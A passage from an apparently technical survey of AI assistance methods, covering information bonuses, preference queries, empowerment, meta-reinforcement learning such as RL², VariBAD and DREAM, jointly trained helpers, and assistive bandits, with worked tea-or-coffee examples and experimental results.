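where $\lambda_{\text{info}}$ is the weight on the penalty and $\epsilon$ is the solver's error. With a weight of 2 and an exact solver, a car whose variance is 1 gives up at most 1 point, and a car whose variance is 1/9 at most 0.2. The planner also keeps a larger safety margin when it is uncertain, so learning about the driver lets it take a more efficient path. That part of the incentive comes from the driving task itself. Over 5,000 simulations, the car succeeded in 94.6 percent of merges and 93.2 percent of intersection crossings, the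 highest rates among the methods compared.

A car can also probe other drivers without a bonus if its planner accounts for the information it will gain later. In a test in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), a car joins a main road with no information about whether an approaching driver is cautious or aggressive. After 0.8 seconds it accelerates to provoke a reaction. This takes it off its preferred course but improves its expected long-term performance. The other driver yields, and the car classifies them as cautious.

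### What the bonus repairs and what it distorts

In the drinks problem, a bonus for information fixes the failure of hindsight optimization. Hindsight optimization scored waiting 0.9 points higher than asking, so any bonus above 0.9 points per bit makes the assistant ask at the start and earn the full 9 points. The only planning over future beliefs the assistant has to do is to work out how much it would learn from the next observation.

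How large the bonus should be depends on the problem. If the user walks to the right jar 80 percent of the time during each wait, waiting also earns part of the bonus. The bonus then has to reach about 1.25 points per bit before the assistant prefers to ask.

A more serious problem is that entropy measures how much the assistant learns, whether or not it can use the answer. Suppose the assistant loses 1 point for each question and receives a bonus of 2 points per bit. It could ask whether the user would rather paint their house blue or green, with both equally likely. The answer provides one bit but affects no decision the assistant will make. With the bonus, the assistant counts a gain of 1 point, but the true value of asking is −1. If there were ten unrelated preferences like this and enough time, it would ask about all ten and lose 10 points.

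The same thing happens when the assistant asks a relevant question too late. Suppose one step is left and the user is equally likely to want tea or coffee. With a bonus of 2, asking scores 1 and serving scores 0, so the assistant asks which drink the user wants and has no time left to serve it.

The argument that Wang and colleagues use also applies to an entropy bonus. It shows that choosing a plan for its information can reduce expected ordinary reward by at most the bonus per bit times the entropy of the current belief. But this limit grows with everything the assistant doesn't know, including things unrelated to its task. A designer can avoid rewarding irrelevant information by including only relevant variables in the belief, which is easier for a car that distinguishes two types of driver than for a general household assistant.

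The relevance of information about another driver depends on what the car is about to do. Sadigh and colleagues describe the ordinary reward in their 2016 experiments as a simple one for avoiding collisions. That reward did not require the car to enter the next lane, but the information bonus still rewarded it for finding out how the driver there would react.

### Choosing which preferences to ask about

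An assistant that asks people directly about their preferences needs a way to choose its questions. In a second project in her thesis, Sadigh showed people two possible trajectories for a car and asked which they preferred. The model gives each trajectory a list of features $\Phi$ and assumes that the person's reward is $w \cdot \Phi$, where the weights $w$ are unknown. If $\varphi$ is the difference between the features of trajectories A and B, the person picks A with probability

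$$f_\varphi(w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\varphi}}$$

Each answer reduces the probability of the weights that fit it poorly. Sadigh's algorithm, called volume removal, looks for the pair of trajectories that guarantees the largest expected reduction whichever answer the person gives:

$$\max_\varphi \min\{\mathbb{E}[1-f_\varphi(w)],\; \mathbb{E}[1-f_{-\varphi}(w)]\}$$

In simulated driving, the method learned the right reward faster than alternatives that did not actively choose their questions or did not construct new trajectories for them.

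Taken literally, this formula gives the highest possible score to a useless question. The two expected reductions always add up to 1, so the smaller one is at most one half, and a pair of identical trajectories reaches that maximum. The person can only guess between them, so their answer halves the weight on every possibility and provides no information. Sadigh's implementation avoids this problem because it replaces $f_\varphi(w)$ with $\min(1, e^{w\cdot\varphi})$ to make sampling faster, and with this replacement identical trajectories remove no volume.

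Information gain, the measure behind the car's bonus, avoids it directly:

$$\text{gain} = \mathcal{H}(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w[\mathcal{H}(\text{answer} \mid w)]$$

The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain given the person's weights. When the two trajectories are identical, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. If half of the plausible weights predict A with 90 percent probability and the other half predict B with 90 percent probability, the gain is 0.53 bits. The original volume formula gives both questions a score of one half, even though only the second is useful.

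Information gain still ignores which decision the assistant has to make. On a long motorway journey, a comparison of two parking manoeuvres might reveal more about $w$ than a comparison of following distances, but it would not help the car choose how to drive now. A question's value for the decision is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_\xi \mathbb{E}[w\cdot\Phi(\xi) \mid \text{answer}]\Big] - \max_\xi \mathbb{E}[w\cdot\Phi(\xi)] - \text{cost}$$

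where $\xi$ is the trajectory the car will follow. This is the value of information for one question followed by one choice. Computing it means finding the best trajectory after each possible answer, which is much easier than planning a whole series of questions but harder than computing entropy.

A compromise that takes less computation is to measure uncertainty about which trajectory is best instead of about the weights. The question about parking then gets no reward. However, choosing between two almost equally good trajectories is rewarded as much as avoiding a serious mistake.

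### Increasing the person's influence instead

The opposite approach leaves the person's goal out of the calculation. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, reward an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations the person could bring about through their own actions. If opening a door raises that number from 8 to 16, the person's empowerment rises from 3 bits to 4. The assistant's reward becomes

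$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the person's empowerment, $c$ is its weight and $R_{\text{original}}$ contains general aims such as avoiding collisions.

In one test, blocks that the assistant could move surrounded a simulated person at the centre of a grid. The table shows the results across 100 trials. The step counts leave out failed trials.

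| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55% | 3.3 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, so the assistant received no further evidence and never corrected its mistake. This happened even when the list of candidate goals included every square, so an incomplete list was not the only cause. An assistant that valued information would have had a reason to ask, or to move the block and see what the person did. The empowerment assistant avoided the problem because a blocked square reduces the number of places the person can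 reach.

Du and colleagues also tested 20 people on a difficult game in which they land a spacecraft with help from a software copilot. Computing true empowerment would have taken too long, so the copilot's bonus was based instead on the spread of final positions in ten random simulations. People landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this bonus and 17 percent with a copilot that lacked it. The bonus led the copilot to stabilize the craft, which made it easier to steer. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

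*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to larger problems by training neural networks to estimate how strongly the person's current action affects future states. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, its assistant scored 91.3 with a simulated cook. An assistant that inferred the cook's reward scored 39.2, the earlier empowerment method scored 5.1, and random actions scored 69.3. Because reward inference did worse than random actions, the comparison is weak evidence of how a good goal-inference system would perform. The paper did not test its assistant with real people.

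The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees a certain average reward for a noisily rational person. The proof assumes that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states and that any state is reachable. It offers no guarantee for a particular person, whose goal may require giving up other options. The paper's example is a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer holiday destinations to choose from. An assistant that only maximized the family's options might work against that decision.

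An assistant that maximizes only empowerment has no reason to find out what someone wants. The person's goal is not part of its score, so learning the goal could not change which action scores best. In the drinks problem, it would try to keep both drinks available even if the user were 99 percent likely to want tea, whereas the exact solution would serve tea immediately. Asking a question could raise its score only if doing so gave the user control, for example if the answer determined which drink the machine poured. The spacecraft copilot would have benefited from knowing the user's goal, because its reward also included landing at the right site, but it could not see which site that was and had no way to ask.

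## A hidden target on a grid: learning to explore from many practice tasks

An information bonus can make an assistant ask questions, but a designer has to choose the bonus's size. Meta-learning instead trains one policy on many practice tasks and scores it on total reward, so the policy can learn to gather information wherever doing so raised that total during training. This method needs no bonus and no planning during the task.

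*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach on a grid of 25 squares, one of which is the goal. The agent gets four tries of 15 steps, each starting from the same corner. Each step on the goal earns 1, and every other step loses 0.1. The goal stays in the same place for all four tries, but the agent can recognize it only by the reward it receives there.

No person takes part, so this is a Bayes-adaptive problem and not an assistance problem.

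### Practice in place of planning

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, proposed the same basic method. Their policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task from the prior and clear the network's memory.
2. Let the network act. At each step, give it the current observation, its last action and the reward that followed.
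3. If the task allows several tries, keep the memory from one try to the next.
4. Adjust the network's weights to raise the total reward over the whole task.

After training, the weights stay fixed, and all further learning takes place in the memory. The name RL² refers to this arrangement, in which a slow reinforcement learning algorithm produces a fast one.

Leaving out discounting, training maximizes

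$$J(\pi) = \sum_\theta b_0(\theta)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \;\Big|\; \theta, \pi\Big]$$

where $b_0$ is the prior over tasks and the policy $\pi$ can use only what it has seen so far. The Bayes-optimal policy is by definition the one that maximizes this quantity, so a perfectly trained network would be Bayes-optimal.

The belief comes from the mix of practice tasks, much as it comes from the mix of simulations in tree search. In the coffee and tea example, the person wants coffee in 73 percent of the practice runs in which they reach for the top shelf, and the network must respond to all of these runs in the same way. The response with the highest average reward is the one an agent would choose after applying Bayes' rule. The method needs only sample tasks, so nobody has to program the rule or write a formula for the prior.

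For this argument to hold, *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) requires a network flexible enough to represent the optimal policy and a training procedure that finds the best possible weights. Even then, the learned policy is optimal only for the prior from which the practice tasks are drawn. For an assistant, those tasks would have to include a simulated person, whose behaviour would then serve as the human model.

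### How close training gets

Duan and colleagues tested the method on slot machines with unknown payout rates. They compared it with the Gittins index, a classic way to compute the Bayes-optimal choice for such problems, though they had to approximate the index. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, the network earned 6.7 on average and the Gittins method 6.6. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins method 463.7.

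To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, and it performed as well as that method. The network could therefore represent a better policy than the one reinforcement learning had found, so of the two conditions, the one about training had failed.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) studied ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks, each 20 steps long and simple enough to solve exactly. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the exact solutions. Mikulik and colleagues also looked for a consistent translation between the network's memory and the exact belief. Translating the memory into the belief didn't change the resulting decisions much, but the reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the memory retains unnecessary detail. For example, only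 the numbers of heads and tails matter when predicting a biased coin, but the network may store heads-tails-heads differently from tails-heads-heads.

Finding the belief in a network's memory is weak evidence that the network has learned to use it. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) could recover beliefs even from an untrained network, because its memory held a jumbled record of everything it had seen.

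### An explicit belief

RL² has to learn what to remember and what to do from the same reward. VariBAD, the method that Zintgraf and colleagues propose, separates the two. It describes each task by a short list of numbers, $m$, whose meaning it learns during training. For the grid, they used five numbers. The method has three parts:

- An encoder reads everything the agent has seen and produces a belief about $m$, in the form of a mean and a spread for each number.
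- A decoder takes a possible value of $m$ and predicts the rewards the agent would receive in each place. It can also predict how the world will respond to actions.
- A policy chooses an action from the agent's position and the belief.

The encoder and decoder learn by maximizing, at each time $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim q_t}\big[\log p(\tau \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}\big)$$

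where $q_t$ is the belief at time $t$ and $\tau$ is the whole run, including everything that happens after $t$. The first term is higher when the belief leads to better predictions. The second measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step, so a change has to improve the predictions enough to justify itself. Together the terms give a lower bound on how probable the model considers the run, a standard technique called variational inference.

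The encoder receives only past steps as input, but its score also depends on predicting future ones. To score well after the agent steps on an empty square, the encoder must produce a belief that rules out that square and leaves the unvisited ones possible.

The policy learns from the task's own reward, with no bonus for reducing uncertainty. Zintgraf and colleagues usually keep the task reward from changing the encoder. The policy receives both the mean and the spread of the belief, so it can act differently when the belief is uncertain. After training, variBAD no longer needs the decoder, and choosing an action takes one pass through the encoder and the policy.

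### Searching the grid

The exact solution searches the grid systematically until it finds the goal, then returns straight to it on later tries. Fifteen steps are too few to check every possible square, so the order of the search matters. In the best plan, the squares saved for the second try all lie on one shortest path from the corner.

VariBAD learned to search in nearly the same way. Its decoder predicted no reward on squares the agent had visited, and its belief narrowed sharply once the agent found the goal. From the third try onwards, it performed as well as an agent that knew the goal, on average over 20 training runs. The exact solution did so from the second try, while posterior sampling needed six tries. An agent using posterior sampling picks one possible goal square, walks directly to it, then picks another, so it often revisits squares.

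Zintgraf and colleagues found that four of the 20 variBAD runs and none of the RL² runs learned the exactly optimal solution, though both methods came close. The runs that fell short usually left scattered squares to search on the second try. RL² also became worse after the fourth try, the last one covered in its training, while variBAD's belief stayed stable.

The methods also work on problems with continuous movement. When a simulated running robot had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards, variBAD and RL² adapted within the first try. A method similar to posterior sampling did well only from the third try onwards.

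### Learning to ask and to use the answer

The grid is a favourable case because searching for the goal and collecting the reward are almost the same activity. The agent tests a square by stepping on it, and if the square is the goal, the agent earns the reward immediately. By contrast, an agent that asks a question earns nothing from it unless it also knows how to use the answer.

In the drinks problem, suppose a policy asks with probability $p$. After hearing the answer, it serves the drink the user named with probability $q$. If it doesn't ask, it guesses, which is worth 0. Asking loses 1 point, and serving is then worth $20q - 10$, so the policy's expected reward is

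$$V = p\,(20q - 11)$$

Asking therefore beats guessing only when $q$ is above 0.55. A new policy has not learned what the answers mean, so $q$ is about 0.5 and each question lowers the score by about 1 point on average. As a result, training makes the policy ask less often.

This also slows down learning to use the answers. $V$ rises with $q$ at a rate of $20p$, so when the policy rarely asks, using answers better barely improves its score. Once $p$ reaches zero, the policy is stuck, because asking slightly more often would lower its reward and getting better at using answers would make no difference. The best policy earns 9, but reaching it requires both changes together. A larger penalty for asking makes this worse. If asking lost 4 points, the policy would have to use the answer correctly 70 percent of the time before asking was worthwhile.

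Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. A robot chef has no reason to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, and it can't learn to cook until it finds them.

Training can sometimes overcome this problem. Wang and colleagues (2016) gave a network five pulls in total on eleven slot machines. One of the first ten machines paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the best machine, so a payout of 0.3 meant machine 3. Pulling the eleventh machine first and using the information earns 20.55 on average, while trying the others one by one earns 11. The network learned the better strategy, but with help. Wang and colleagues presented each payout in a form that was easy to tell apart from the others, and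 they rewarded random behaviour early in training, then phased that reward out.

Kuo and colleagues removed the special format and gave the network the payout as an ordinary number. RL² learned to pull the eleventh machine first but did not use the result consistently. A second network, whose design closely resembles variBAD and whose memory was trained by predicting the next observation and reward, found the optimal policy. Prediction helps because the network can learn that a payout of 0.3 goes with a high reward on machine 3 even while its policy still uses that fact poorly.

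In the tiger problem, by contrast, both networks learned to listen before opening a door in the easier versions, even though listening loses 1 point. Finding the treasure gains 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100, so opening a door at random loses 45 on average. Training can therefore favour listening merely as a way to avoid opening a door, before the policy has learned to use the sounds, which is not the case in the drinks problem. When the tiger also moved and the sounds were less reliable, only the predictive network came close to the optimal reward.

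Liu and colleagues found that prediction is not always enough. In one of their tasks, an agent can reach its goal faster by taking coloured buses, but the buses' destinations change from task to task. The agent can learn all the destinations by touching a map. A variant of RL² ignored the map and walked to the goal, earning no more than an agent that never explored. VariBAD learned more slowly and reached about the same score. In another task, the agent sees through a camera and has to walk around a barrier to read a sign that names the colour of the right object. An agent loses 1 point for taking the wrong object, so the agents that learned exploration and exploitation together avoided all the objects and scored close to 0.

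### Training exploration separately

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, DREAM, breaks the deadlock by training two policies with separate objectives. It requires a label for each practice task, such as a number for each training kitchen, but not for the tasks it meets later. Training works as follows:

1. An exploitation policy practises with an encoded version of the label, $z$. It can learn to cook in kitchen 12 without having to search for anything.
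2. A penalty on the amount of information in $z$ strips out whatever this policy does not need, such as the colour of the kitchen walls.
3. An exploration policy practises gathering the information that remains in $z$. A decoder $q$ tries to predict $z$ from what the exploration policy has seen, $\tau_t$, and each step earns

$$\log q(z \mid \tau_{t+1}) - \log q(z \mid \tau_t) - c$$

where $c$ is a small penalty that discourages unnecessary steps. In a new task, the exploration policy acts first, the decoder estimates $z$ from what it finds, and the exploitation policy uses the estimate.

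In the drinks problem, the label would reveal whether the user wants tea or coffee, so the exploitation policy could learn to serve the right drink from the label alone. Asking would earn the exploration policy a reward of about 0.69 minus $c$ as soon as the decoder could interpret the answer, even if the exploitation policy had never used an answer. Asking which colour to paint the house would earn nothing, because $z$ would not contain the colour. DREAM therefore avoids the main flaw of the entropy bonus.

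Liu and colleagues confirmed this by adding grey buses that never led anywhere useful. DREAM ignored them, but a version without the penalty on $z$ wasted time riding them. DREAM also read the map and was the only method to read the sign. In a cooking task, it checked what was in each fridge and then fetched the right ingredients, even in a kitchen it had not practised in. The variant of RL² earned 3.8 times less reward there.

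They also proved that DREAM's separate objectives lead to the same reward as knowing the task in advance, if exploration lasts long enough to reveal everything relevant and the networks are flexible enough. For a simple bandit problem, they proved that RL² needs more practice than DREAM to learn to explore, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

### Free exploration and paid exploration

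DREAM's guarantee concerns only the reward earned after exploration ends. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a general choice in meta-learning. If a task consists of $N$ tries and the first $K$ are free, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=K+1}^{N} G_k\Big]$$

where $G_k$ is the reward from try $k$. The grid experiment used $K = 0$, so the agent paid for every step of its search. Liu and colleagues used $K = 1$. Beck and colleagues point out that a free period encourages the agent to take more risks.

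An assistant rarely has a free period, because questions take up the user's time from the start. Suppose that a user is 99 percent likely to want tea, wants the same drink every time, and reveals which drink only when asked. Serving tea is worth 9.8 points on average and serving the drink the user names is worth 10, so knowing the answer adds 0.2 points per drink. If asking loses no points, the assistant should always ask. If asking loses 1 point, it should ask only when it expects to serve more than five drinks. DREAM's exploration policy is designed to recover everything that could affect the best action, however little a mistake would matter, and doesn't weigh the value of an answer against the points lost by asking. The penalty $c$ is a setting the designer chooses, not the actual loss from asking.

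How far ahead the training objective looks also matters. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on slot machines and on a grid with hidden holes, with no bonus for exploring. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best possible, it scored 0.67 on the grid when each layout lasted for 30 tries on average. When they reduced its memory to about a quarter of the original length, the score fell to 0.12. When each layout lasted for a single try on average, the score fell slightly below 0, because the agent had little later use for what it found out.

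Rentschler and Roberts then trained the network to maximize reward only on the current try. Its score on the grid fell to 0.41, as expected if the agent had less reason to explore to help later tries. Its score with the slot machines hardly changed. They suggest that the network's choices became somewhat random when it was uncertain, much as in posterior sampling, and so produced useful information by accident. Such randomness would not help in the drinks problem, where guessing reveals nothing useful and the agent can learn only by deliberately asking a question.

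### When real tasks differ from practice

A meta-trained policy cannot easily change its prior, because the prior is built into its weights. Wang and colleagues trained networks on pairs of slot machines whose payout rates always added up to 1, so a loss on one machine was evidence for a higher payout rate on the other. These networks did very well on similar pairs, but on pairs with independent rates they did worse than a network trained on such pairs.

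The drinks problem shows how such a mismatch can stop an assistant from asking. The table compares two perfectly trained policies, one trained on users who were equally likely to want either drink and the other on users who nearly always wanted tea.

| Share wanting tea in practice | What the policy learns | Reward if 99% of real users want tea | Reward if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ask, then serve | 9 | 9 |
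| 99% | Serve tea immediately | 9.8 | 0 |

Both policies are Bayes-optimal for the tasks they practised on. The first asks some unnecessary questions and loses 0.8 points. The second loses 9 points when its prior is wrong, and because it never asks, it receives no evidence that its users have changed.

Some differences between practice and test tasks do less harm. Kuo and colleagues trained networks on a task with a moving tiger and sounds that were right 70 percent of the time, then tested them with sounds that were right 80 percent. The predictive network lost 15.9 points on average, which was close to the best possible, while RL² lost 25.6. But when tasks differ more from practice, Zintgraf and colleagues expect that the encoder will form the wrong belief and that the policy will not have learned how to act on a belief so unlike those it was trained on. They suggest that poor predictions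 from the decoder could be a sign that the agent needs more training.

Another response is to practise on a much wider range of tasks, so that fewer situations are unfamiliar. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces the field from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large general-purpose agent whose training includes an automated curriculum that selects its practice tasks. This selection also affects the agent's prior. If a curriculum showed coffee drinkers more often because the agent found them difficult, the agent would learn to expect more of them than it will meet.

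*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that even completely successful training produces a Bayes-optimal agent, which treats an unfamiliar situation as if it knew the odds, whereas people tend to be more careful when they don't know them. The paper changes the training procedure so that agents act differently when they recognize that they lack knowledge. In its experiments on simple decision problems, agents learn to do this.

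## Helpers trained together with simulated users

An assistant that learns by practice needs a person to practise with, so in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained a second neural network to play that role. Both networks are recurrent, like those in the previous section, and receive the same reward, but only the simulated person, called the "principal", receives the task as input. After training, a real person takes the principal's place.

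### Two networks, one of them informed

The two agents share a grid of 25 squares with ten objects of two kinds. Each object of the target kind earns the pair 1 point, and each object of the other kind loses 1. Both agents can move one square at a time, for ten steps. The principal knows which kind is the target. The assistant sees only the grid and where the principal goes. Training repeats three steps:

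1. Draw 100 tasks and clear both memories.
2. Let both agents act. Each usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally a random one.
3. Adjust both networks using the rewards the pair earned.

Agent $i$ rates an action by $Q_i(h,a)$, its estimate of the pair's future reward if it takes action $a$ after seeing the history $h$. Training reduces the squared error

$$\Big[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(h_{t+1}, a') - Q_i(h_t, a_t)\Big]^2$$

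where $r_t$ is the shared reward. The agents that searched for a hidden goal in the previous section received each reward as an input. Here the assistant does not, so it has to work out the target from the principal's behaviour. The principal's network serves as the human model, and it keeps changing as the assistant learns.

In one version of the game, the principal lost 0.4 points each time it moved. The table gives average scores on new tasks.

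| Pair | Total, free movement | Assistant's share | Total, with penalty | Assistant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that sees the target | 4.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Trained assistant | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Assistant without memory | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Principal alone | 4.0 | – | 1.2 | – |

The penalty made the principal leave most of the work to the assistant, which could learn the target even from the principal's decision to stay put. *Training an Interactive Helper* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) shows this clearly in an earlier experiment, where objects appear one at a time at the ends of a strip of five squares. The principal collects the first object if it is good and otherwise stands still, which lets the helper infer that the other kind is good. The pair averaged 9.29 points out of 10, compared with 5.99 for a principal working alone, and the principal made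 about 4 moves per episode instead of 29.

### Following and asking

In another experiment on the grid, each agent could see only the squares next to it, and all the objects were around the edge. The assistant learned to follow the principal until the principal did something that revealed the target, and then to collect objects by itself. The pair averaged 4.7 points, 1.9 of them from the assistant. Following the principal took time, but the assistant lost few points by doing so, because collecting objects without knowing the target earns nothing on average.

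In an L-shaped corridor with a single object, the agents learned to ask and answer a question through their movements. The principal lost 0.1 points for each move, and in half the tasks the assistant could see the target for itself. The principal did not know which half it was in, so volunteering the answer would often have wasted a move. Instead, an assistant that did not know the target asked by moving into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it.

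The assistant earned 0.5 points on average and the principal lost 0.1. If half the objects are worth collecting, the assistant could have earned at most 0.5, and would have earned 0.25 by collecting only when it could see the target. But the experiment had only eight possible tasks, and the agents had practised on all of them. Asking also lost few points, because the assistant's own moves carried no penalty and the principal needed only a few moves to answer. In the drinks problem, asking loses a whole point before the assistant has learned to use the answer, and this experiment did not test whether joint training can overcome that.

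### A test with ten people

For the final experiment, Woodward and colleagues replaced the symbolic grid with images and the two kinds of object with lemons and plums. Training became unstable, and 64 percent of runs failed even with a modified method in which the two networks shared part of their value estimate. Ten people then each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without one.

People averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone, a significant improvement. The assistant and its original training partner averaged 4.6. In 12 percent of the games with people, the assistant misread the person and collected the wrong fruit throughout. In the rest, the pairs averaged 4.7, as good as the assistant and its training partner. These averages imply that pairs earned only about half a point per game when the assistant misread the person, far less than people earned alone.

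### Signals that no user knows

Woodward and colleagues attribute the wrong inferences to the assistant adapting too closely to the principal it trained with. They also saw signs of this in the experiment where the assistant followed the principal. Both agents tended to make the same first move in every game, but the direction of that move differed between training runs.

The main weakness of training both sides together is that shared reward favours any signal that both networks can interpret, whether or not a person would use it. For example, a real user might stand still because they are thinking, and a helper trained on the strip could then infer that the good objects are bad.

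The drinks problem shows how many points an assistant can lose by relying on a private code. Suppose the simulated user can answer the assistant's question only by raising the left or right hand. Training might produce a code in which left means tea or one in which left means coffee, and either code earns the full 9 points. If a real user follows the other code, the assistant loses 1 point for asking and 10 for serving the wrong drink. When real users are equally likely to follow either code, the assistant averages −1, while one that never asked would average 0. Asking is worthwhile only if more than 55 percent of users share the assistant's code.

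Researchers test for private codes by pairing agents from separate training runs. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid each other by swerving. Each run settles on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method that uses known symmetries of a task to find strategies that do not depend on such choices. In the drinks example, the method would randomly swap left and right for one player during training. Neither code would then earn more than −1, so the assistant would stop asking. This removes the private code but does not supply one that people understand. In preliminary tests on the card game Hanabi, though, Hu and colleagues' agents scored higher with human partners than agents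 trained in the usual way.

An agent can also fail with a stranger simply because they end up in situations it never met in training. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents in the cooking game Overcooked. In one kitchen the pairs scored 163, but agents from different pairs scored only 59 together. The researchers then started the practice games from situations that had come up when they mixed the pairs. They still trained each agent only with its own kind, so the agents had no chance to agree on signals across runs. Scores with strangers rose to 140, so most of the original failures came from unfamiliar situations, which more varied practice can fix. Varied practice was not enough in new kitchens where one cook has information the other lacks. The ten-person test does not show how many of its wrong inferences came from unfamiliar situations.

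People also have conventions that agents do not find by themselves. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, calculated how often plays should fail if hints meant only what they literally say. Human plays failed 26 percentage points less often than predicted, and plays by the most advanced agents they studied failed 22 points less often. People and agents were similar in most situations but differed greatly after hints that pointed to a card other than the one they described. When these were colour hints, human plays failed 61 points less often than predicted, and the agents' plays 14 points less often. The agents still scored higher than the average human game, so a high score with a training partner is little evidence that an agent will understand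 people. The human players came from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players may differ.

Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many different principals. Another option is to keep the simulated person fixed, perhaps using a model fitted to recordings of real people. A fixed simulated person cannot develop a code with the assistant, but the assistant then depends on the designer's model of how people behave.

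### When the person is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, by Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), examines one way that model can be wrong. People do not always know what they want, though designers usually assume they do. For example, someone who has never tasted durian does not know whether they like it, so their early choices are partly experiments.

The setting is a row of slot machines. In each round the person requests a machine, the robot pulls either that machine or a different one, and the person sees the payout. The robot sees only the requests. If the person knew which machine was best and only occasionally requested another by mistake, the robot could do well by always pulling the one they had requested most often.

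The same rule can keep a person who is still learning from finding out what they like. Suppose they would like drink A half the time and drink B 80 percent of the time, but B disappointed them on the first try. They now usually ask for A and occasionally ask for B. A robot that assumes they know their own taste treats each request for B as a slip and serves A. They never learn that B is better, and they get 0.3 fewer satisfying drinks per round on average than they would with B. The robot also grows more confident in A, because its interference keeps them asking for A. Chan and colleagues proved that a robot following the most-requested rule can lock a greedy learner into the wrong choice permanently. A better robot would sometimes serve B unasked, less and less often over time, and otherwise serve the drink the person had requested most often. Chan and colleagues proved that this approach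 finds the best option in the long run, provided that the person most often asks for whatever has pleased them most on average.

They used four machines, 50 rounds, and payout probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They simulated people with five ways of learning, plus a person who already knew the best machine but chose at random 10 percent of the time, and trained a separate recurrent network to assist each one. The table shows the change in the total number of payouts with assistance, averaged over 100,000 simulated games.

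| How the simulated person learns | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes they already know |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best so far, or at random 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Posterior sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines that might be good (a model of human play) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (near-optimal) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

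When the robot assumed that a learner already knew what they wanted, its help was worse than no help in four of five cases. When it modeled the learner correctly, it helped every learner except the near-optimal one, who did worse than without help. A robot that simply followed that learner's requests would have avoided this loss, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training.

A person who stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss is a mediocre gambler but the easiest to help. They repeat a machine only if it just paid, so the robot can work out every payout from their choices and pick machines as well as if it had seen the payouts itself. With the robot's help, this person fell 3.5 payouts short of always playing the best machine, close to the best unassisted learner's shortfall of 3.2. Across 12 learning rules, people whose early requests revealed more about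 the best machine did better with assistance.

In another version, the robot moved first and either pulled a machine or gave the person the turn. It could observe a request only by giving up its own choice. The trained robot began by pulling all the machines evenly so that the person could learn about them. It then let the person choose for a while, and finally pulled the machine they seemed to prefer. A robot trained for someone who already knew the best machine skipped the first stage. The user in the drinks problem always knows the answer, but here the robot has to use some turns to help the person learn it before giving up others to find out what it is.

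All the people in these experiments were simulated and followed simple rules. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* paired real people with bandit-playing agents and found that a team could outperform either member playing alone. How well an agent played alone did not necessarily predict how well its team did.

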